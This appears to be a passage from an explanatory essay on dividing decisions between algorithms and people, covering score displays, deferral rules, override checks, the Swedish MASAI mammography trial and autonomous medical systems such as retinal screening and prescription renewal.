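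The decisions may improve, but the manager and the judge are acting on false figures. Xu and Dean call this "accountability laundering" because the designer gets the desired decisions while the people who sign them have to answer for the results. The distortion may also stop working once a judge discovers it, because the judge can work backward to the true figure and apply their own preferences to it. That gives the designer a reason to exaggerate further. In Xu and Dean's model, if the designer and the decision-maker have different aims and each anticipates the other, the algorithm can convey only a range that contains the ideal decision, or nothing at all if their aims are far enough apart.

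One answer is to rule out false statements. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that their coarser scores are not deceptive, because the designer announces the cutoff and every statement about it is true. By that standard, a designer may report "above 50 percent" but not a false 0.94. True statements can still mislead, however. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive people by choosing which true facts to highlight, and Noti and colleagues see no formal distinction between simplifying a problem for someone and manipulating them.

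A designer cannot avoid the problem by displaying the plain prediction either, because somebody still has to choose the outcome it predicts, the scale and the default action. Albright's evidence from Kentucky also suggests that a recommendation changes decisions independently of the prediction behind it. Every display has some influence, so the objection is strongest when the influence depends on the person not knowing about it. The false 0.94 stops working once the manager learns the rule, whereas a cutoff or a policy of giving advice only in certain cases can still work when everyone knows how it operates. A court could require designers to publish the rule and test whether it still improves decisions after judges have read it.

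Even with disclosure, someone must still decide whose aims the display should serve. The rule that learns from people's mistakes counts a decision as a mistake if reversing it would have improved the recorded outcome. In Virginia, it would have counted some of the judges' leniency toward young offenders as a mistake and recommended against it. A display supports a judge's authority when it helps the judge combine evidence correctly, but it takes away part of that authority when it is used to defeat a lawful aim.

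Tailoring the display to each decision maker makes both problems worse. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a cutoff for each loan specialist would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points and give about 45 percent of them a nonstandard cutoff. In a court, two judges could see different statements about the same defendant, and neither the defendant nor an appeal judge would know why unless the court kept a record of each display.

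The person who decides should also be able to see the full score on request. Some who looked at it would lose the benefit of the simpler display, but many may not want the extra detail. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let loan specialists choose, more than half preferred a simple above-or-below signal or no AI at all to the exact probability. Those who chose the simple signal were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus per case to get it. A display is hard to call manipulative if the person using it chose it and can switch it off.

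## Which cases the person should decide, and how overrides are checked

Even a well-designed display takes time to review, and in many cases the reviewer has nothing to add to the prediction. An agency can instead use deferral, a rule that sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the algorithm. People then lose the final say in the cases the algorithm decides, so the agency has to justify how it divides the cases.

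### The deferral rule

For a case with recorded facts x, let A(x) be the expected loss if the algorithm decides, H(x) the expected loss if the person decides, and k the cost of the person's time. The case should go to the person if

H(x) + k < A(x).

In the bail example from the last section, with a threshold of 0.40, releasing every defendant produced a loss of 0.35 per case, where 1 is the harm from one bad outcome. A judge who decided without advice reduced the loss to 0.28, so the judge should decide these cases if holding a hearing adds less than 0.07 to the loss per case.

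At a score of 0.05, releasing everyone gives an average loss of 0.05 per case. A judge who could foresee every outcome would detain the right 5 percent and reduce the loss by 0.03, to 0.02. At a score of 0.40, the same foresight would reduce the loss by 0.24. A person's time is therefore usually most useful on cases near the threshold. But when the algorithm's data are poor, as with a newborn who has no records, a person who can ask questions may do better whatever the score.

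### How an algorithm learns when to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model to make predictions and to choose who decides, both at once. For each past case, they need the recorded facts, the correct answer and the answer that an expert gave. Their method treats "ask the expert" as one more possible answer, so a model that chooses among five diagnoses has six outputs. Training minimizes

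−log P(correct diagnosis) − e × log P(ask the expert),

where e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. This raises the probability of the correct diagnosis in every case, and the probability of asking in cases like those the expert got right. With a new patient, the model asks the expert if that output has the highest probability. To allow for the expert's time, *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a version in which each consultation has a fixed cost on top of the cost of any error.

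Many institutions lack the necessary data. A hospital can ask specialists to establish the correct reading of an old X-ray, but a court cannot find out what a jailed defendant would have done. Decisions people made with the algorithm's advice are also a poor guide to how they would decide without it. Collecting new expert answers is expensive, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) studies how to train a rule with fewer of them. Pooling everyone's past decisions gives more data, but the rule then fits an average judge, who may be much better or worse than the one on duty.

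### When people change

A deferral rule fails if people stop performing as they did in the training data. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 83 percent of cancer-free women in the early morning but 72 percent in the late morning. A rule that ignores fatigue would send them the same cases at both times.

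Mou and colleagues trained rules that allow for such changes and tested them on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. Under these rules, the algorithm handled more cases as the radiologist tired. The combined system's score for telling patients with a condition from those without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between the rules visible. A real hospital should therefore expect a smaller gain, and it could also reduce fatigue by giving its radiologists more breaks.

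A rule can track someone's recent accuracy only on the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a radiologist after a bad hour, there is no evidence to show when the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending the radiologist an occasional case to check, although that patient would get the decision-maker who currently looks worse.

Deferral can also change how people decide. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* compares two readings of the same 758 mammograms. In the first, during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists caught 61 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 98 percent of the other women. In the second, a study where half of the images showed cancer, radiologists caught 81 percent but cleared only 67 percent. A hospital that sends its radiologists only suspicious images should expect a similar shift, so their record from ordinary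 work may be a poor estimate of H(x).

The message shown with a deferred case can also affect the person's decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. Some clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For others, the screen hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

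Where the model was wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent when they saw its prediction. Hiding the prediction and showing a message instead restored some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message failed to give needed treatment more often than those working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message implied nothing about whether the patient had the condition.

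Deferral can change people's decisions, but simulations usually assume that they decide a deferred case as they would without an algorithm. The mammogram readers became more willing to see disease and the clinicians less willing to treat it, so even the direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. A hospital therefore has to measure H(x) while the deferral rule and its message are in use. Different messages may also be worth testing, since *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that people judged wildlife conservation data more accurately when they learned of the deferral but did not see the model's prediction.

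### A well-informed person with the wrong threshold

A person may make worse decisions than the algorithm because they know too little or because they want something different from their organization. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an organization that sees a risk score and then either acts on it or hands the case to an expert. The expert sees the score and one private fact but has a different risk threshold from the organization, so the two want different decisions when the risk lies between their thresholds.

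Xu proves that handing the case to the expert is strictly better for the organization only if the private fact can move the risk below both thresholds when it is reassuring and above both when it is alarming. Either way, the organization would agree with the expert's decision if it knew the fact.

In the earlier example, a child protection agency with a threshold of 0.40 gains 3 units from a needed investigation and loses 2 from a needless one. Suppose a hotline worker there dislikes ordering investigations and orders them only above 0.60. The worker questions the caller and learns a fact that is alarming for 80 percent of families who will have the bad outcome and 20 percent of the others. The table gives the results for 100 families at each of three scores.

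| Score | Risk if the fact is reassuring | Risk if it is alarming | Gain if the algorithm decides | Gain if the worker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 200 | 184 |

At 0.50, the worker's knowledge doubles the gain. At 0.20, the worker never finds enough reason to investigate, so the call changes nothing. At 0.80, the worker dismisses 32 families whose remaining risk, 0.50, is high enough that the agency would want to investigate them, and 16 of them go on to have the bad outcome. A worker who asked no questions would have investigated all 100 families and done better, so more information can make a biased person's decisions worse.

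Xu shows that such cases exist whenever the thresholds differ and the private fact is never conclusive. A law that requires a human decision in every case will then harm some of the people it is meant to protect, even if the worker improves decisions about others. In this example, the agency should investigate automatically at 0.80 and let the worker decide at 0.50.

In the model, the organization's threshold is correct by assumption. If the agency chose 0.40 because it ignored what investigations do to families, the worker's reluctance to investigate would help correct that mistake, and automatic investigation would remove the correction. The agency also has to know the worker's threshold and how informative the private facts are. Xu acknowledges that separating bias from private information is difficult with real data.

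### Asking people about part of a case

Deferral usually gives a person a whole case or none of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, propose a rule for dispatching parts of a case to people. An AI assesses every factor in a file, a person assesses only a few of them, and someone then makes the final decision with both sets of assessments. In the simplest version, the value of asking a person about one factor is

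b² × v,

where v is how much the person's assessments vary in ways that the AI's assessments cannot predict, and b is how strongly that unpredicted part is related to the outcome.

Suppose an AI rates every allegation of abuse two points too low but puts them in the same order as a hotline worker would. Asking the worker adds nothing, because the agency can add two points to each rating. But suppose the AI gives nearly every caller the same rating for credibility, while workers' ratings vary widely and help predict harm. Then a worker should assess credibility.

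Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with reviews divided into ten aspects such as novelty and clarity. Human assessments of three well-chosen aspects, together with the AI's assessments, predicted a paper's average score almost as well as human assessments of all ten. Choosing aspects by their importance alone, or by how much the AI and people disagreed, worked much worse.

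However, the researchers used a language model to extract the human assessments from complete reviews, rather than asking reviewers about just three aspects. Those reviewers had considered the whole paper. The rule also chose the same aspects for every paper, so it is better evidence for a shorter review form than for adapting the questions to each case. A person who checks only listed factors could also miss a fact nobody thought to list, like the broken leg.

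### A tiebreaker instead of an adviser

Another option is to stop giving people the algorithm's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an algorithm judge each case independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this approach with more than 41,000 recorded judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The approach was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

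People who received AI advice tended to keep their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34 percent of the time, while independent tiebreakers sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people with advice rejected its answer 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for tiebreakers. Tiebreakers were still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements.

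If people are right with probability h, the algorithm is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the arrangement is

h × a + h² × (1 − a) + h × (1 − h) × a.

With h at 0.70 and a at 0.80, the formula gives about 0.83, which is better than either alone. With h at 0.51, it gives only 0.66, far below the algorithm's 0.80. The arrangement therefore needs people who are reasonably good at the task. It also gains less than the formula implies if they tend to make the same errors as the algorithm.

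Second opinions take time, and the tiebreaker had to decide 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. A tiebreaker who reads only the file also lacks the first person's private information. If a hotline worker hears that a violent former partner has moved back in, the tiebreaker has to be told too. Otherwise the tiebreaker will probably side with the algorithm, which was wrong because it also lacked that fact.

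### Mammography in Sweden

Breast screening provides the best evidence of how a division of labor works in practice. European programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to double reading or AI-supported screening, in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 percent of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they could also turn on marks over suspicious areas after finishing their own reading. For the very highest scores, they were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.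 If the software failed to produce a score, the mammogram got the usual double reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the main results, including the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
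| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. The difference in how many cancers were diagnosed between one screening and the next could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, which was its aim.

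A radiologist read every mammogram, and the algorithm determined only which ones to defer to a second radiologist. The results are therefore good evidence that most mammograms don't need two readers, but they don't show that any can be cleared without a radiologist.

The trial introduced the scores, the marks and the new division of readings together, so we cannot tell which of them led to the extra detections. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence how radiologists read, making them more alert when cancer was likely and less prone to false alarms when it was not. All 16 radiologists used the same AI system and make of scanner, and most were very experienced. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so some of the extra cancers may be ones that would never have caused harm.

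### How hard an override should be

An organization that gives people the final say can still control how easily they override an algorithm. Allegheny County does this with defaults and supervisors. According to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 is in the home, and not to investigate if the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least 7. In both cases, the worker sees the name of the protocol instead of the score. Supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. In the tool's early years, they overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins.

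Requiring a supervisor's approval adds a second opinion without stopping overrides, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found during the glitch. But it also makes disagreeing with the tool harder. In interviews cited in the county's summary, some workers said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Because every flagged report required approval, we can't tell from this evidence whether the requirement improved the overrides that remained.

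Requiring written reasons takes less work, but it is a weak check if almost any reason is accepted, as it was from judges in Kentucky and Virginia. A better rule would have people state whether the override rests on a fact missing from the data, an error in the data or an aim the score leaves out. The agency could then check whether the missing facts people cite predict outcomes, and debate the aims openly.

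Of these checks, only outcome feedback could teach people which of their overrides were mistakes. In the Swedish trial, the increase in cancer detection was 20 percent among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent among all the women in the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from the test results of women they recalled, though the trial did not test this.

Feedback to bail judges would be one-sided because courts can observe pretrial misconduct only among people who were released, and reporting only the failures would probably make judges harsher. A court could instead show each judge the misconduct rate among everyone they released against the tool's advice, next to the rate the tool predicted for them. Hiding the score from investigators, as Allegheny County does, would also help because their findings would then provide a check that isn't influenced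 by the score.

A cap limits the share of cases in which a person may override the algorithm. People may readily accept a cap, as they did when Dietvorst and colleagues let them overrule half of a model's forecasts. But the cap's effect on accuracy depends on how people use their overrides.

In the earlier hotline example, overriding only for the 160 families where a violent partner had returned gained 130 units, while also overriding for agitated callers, for a total of 425 families, lost 20. A cap of 160 overrides would restore the full gain if the worker saved them all for the families with returning partners. If the worker used them on both kinds of family as calls came in, the expected loss would be about 7.5 units. A strict cap could also leave a worker unable to act on an obvious danger at the end of the month, so it would be safer to require a supervisor's approval for overrides beyond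 the cap.

### Override rights that depend on a record

A court could also let judges override the algorithm more freely if their past overrides turned out well. The bail research offers some support for this, since judges' performance in earlier cases predicted their performance in later ones, while their backgrounds were of little use in predicting it.

However, a reliable record takes a long time to build. If about 15 percent of released defendants commit misconduct, the misconduct rate for a judge with 100 released defendants has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A court would need at least 850 released defendants per judge to detect a difference of 2.4 points, which was the average harm from overrides in the mid-Atlantic city. Some judges there had little more than 100 cases.

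Rankings can also be unfair or change behavior for the worse. A doctor who accepts the sickest patients will look worse than one who avoids them, unless the ranking adjusts for facts that may not be on record. A judge can improve a misconduct rate by jailing more people, since nobody sees the needless detentions. A judge who shows mercy for a lawful reason may look like a poor predictor. Even if the ranking were accurate, similar defendants would get different procedures depending on who heard the case, and court administrators would gain power over judges who are supposed to be independent. Mou and colleagues warn that organizations could use records of experts' accuracy to monitor individual workers, and recommend using these records only for the deferral decision.

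Someone who loses the right to override also cannot show that they have improved, for the same reason that a deferral rule cannot detect a radiologist's recovery. One remedy is to let them record the decision they would have made, so that the court can score it in cases where the outcome becomes known.

It may be better to use records to choose who settles disagreements. In simulations by Berger and colleagues, using a high-performing tiebreaker was 6 to 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice, depending on that person's skill. Using a low-performing tiebreaker was 1 to 3 points less accurate. A hospital could therefore give disputed cases to its best diagnosticians without excluding anyone else's judgment. It would still have to rank its diagnosticians, but mistakes in the ranking would do less damage.

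### Systems that act without approval of each case

Some medical systems already act without a person approving each result. One screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in a trial with 900 people with diabetes, the system detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. No specialist checked its readings at the point of care. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the system in 2018.

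If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a system with this accuracy would refer about 174 of them to a specialist and miss 26. It would also refer about 74 healthy people, who would have an unnecessary appointment. A specialist therefore examines everyone with a positive result, and the algorithm makes the final decision only for people it clears. Regular screening provides another chance to find the disease in those it missed.

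Utah announced a pilot in January 2026 in which software from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for chronic conditions. A renewal continues a treatment that a doctor has already chosen, so the software has less to decide than it would with a new prescription. Under the announced terms, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acted alone. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2 percent, since that rate would produce 250 renewals without an error about 5 percent of the time. That rate might be tolerable if the errors caused harmless delays, but not if they caused dangerous drug interactions.

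In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, while the heads of AI at Meta and OpenAI spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge. Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car.

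Retinal screening and prescription renewals are tasks in Amodei's sense, but errors in a narrow task can still harm patients. An organization should let a system act alone only where there are few possible decisions and someone has measured its errors on the patients it will serve. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model that was already in clinical use when an outside evaluation found that it ranked patients poorly. It scored a patient with sepsis above one without about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. After launch, people must keep measuring errors by checking a random sample of cases, including those the system classifies as easy.

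The system also needs a way to pass a case to a person with the time and authority to decide it. Patients should be able to request this themselves, because the system may fail to detect that a case is outside its competence. When no clinician approves the result, the clinic and the developer cannot shift the blame to a clinician, so they should agree on who is liable for which errors before the system treats its first patient.
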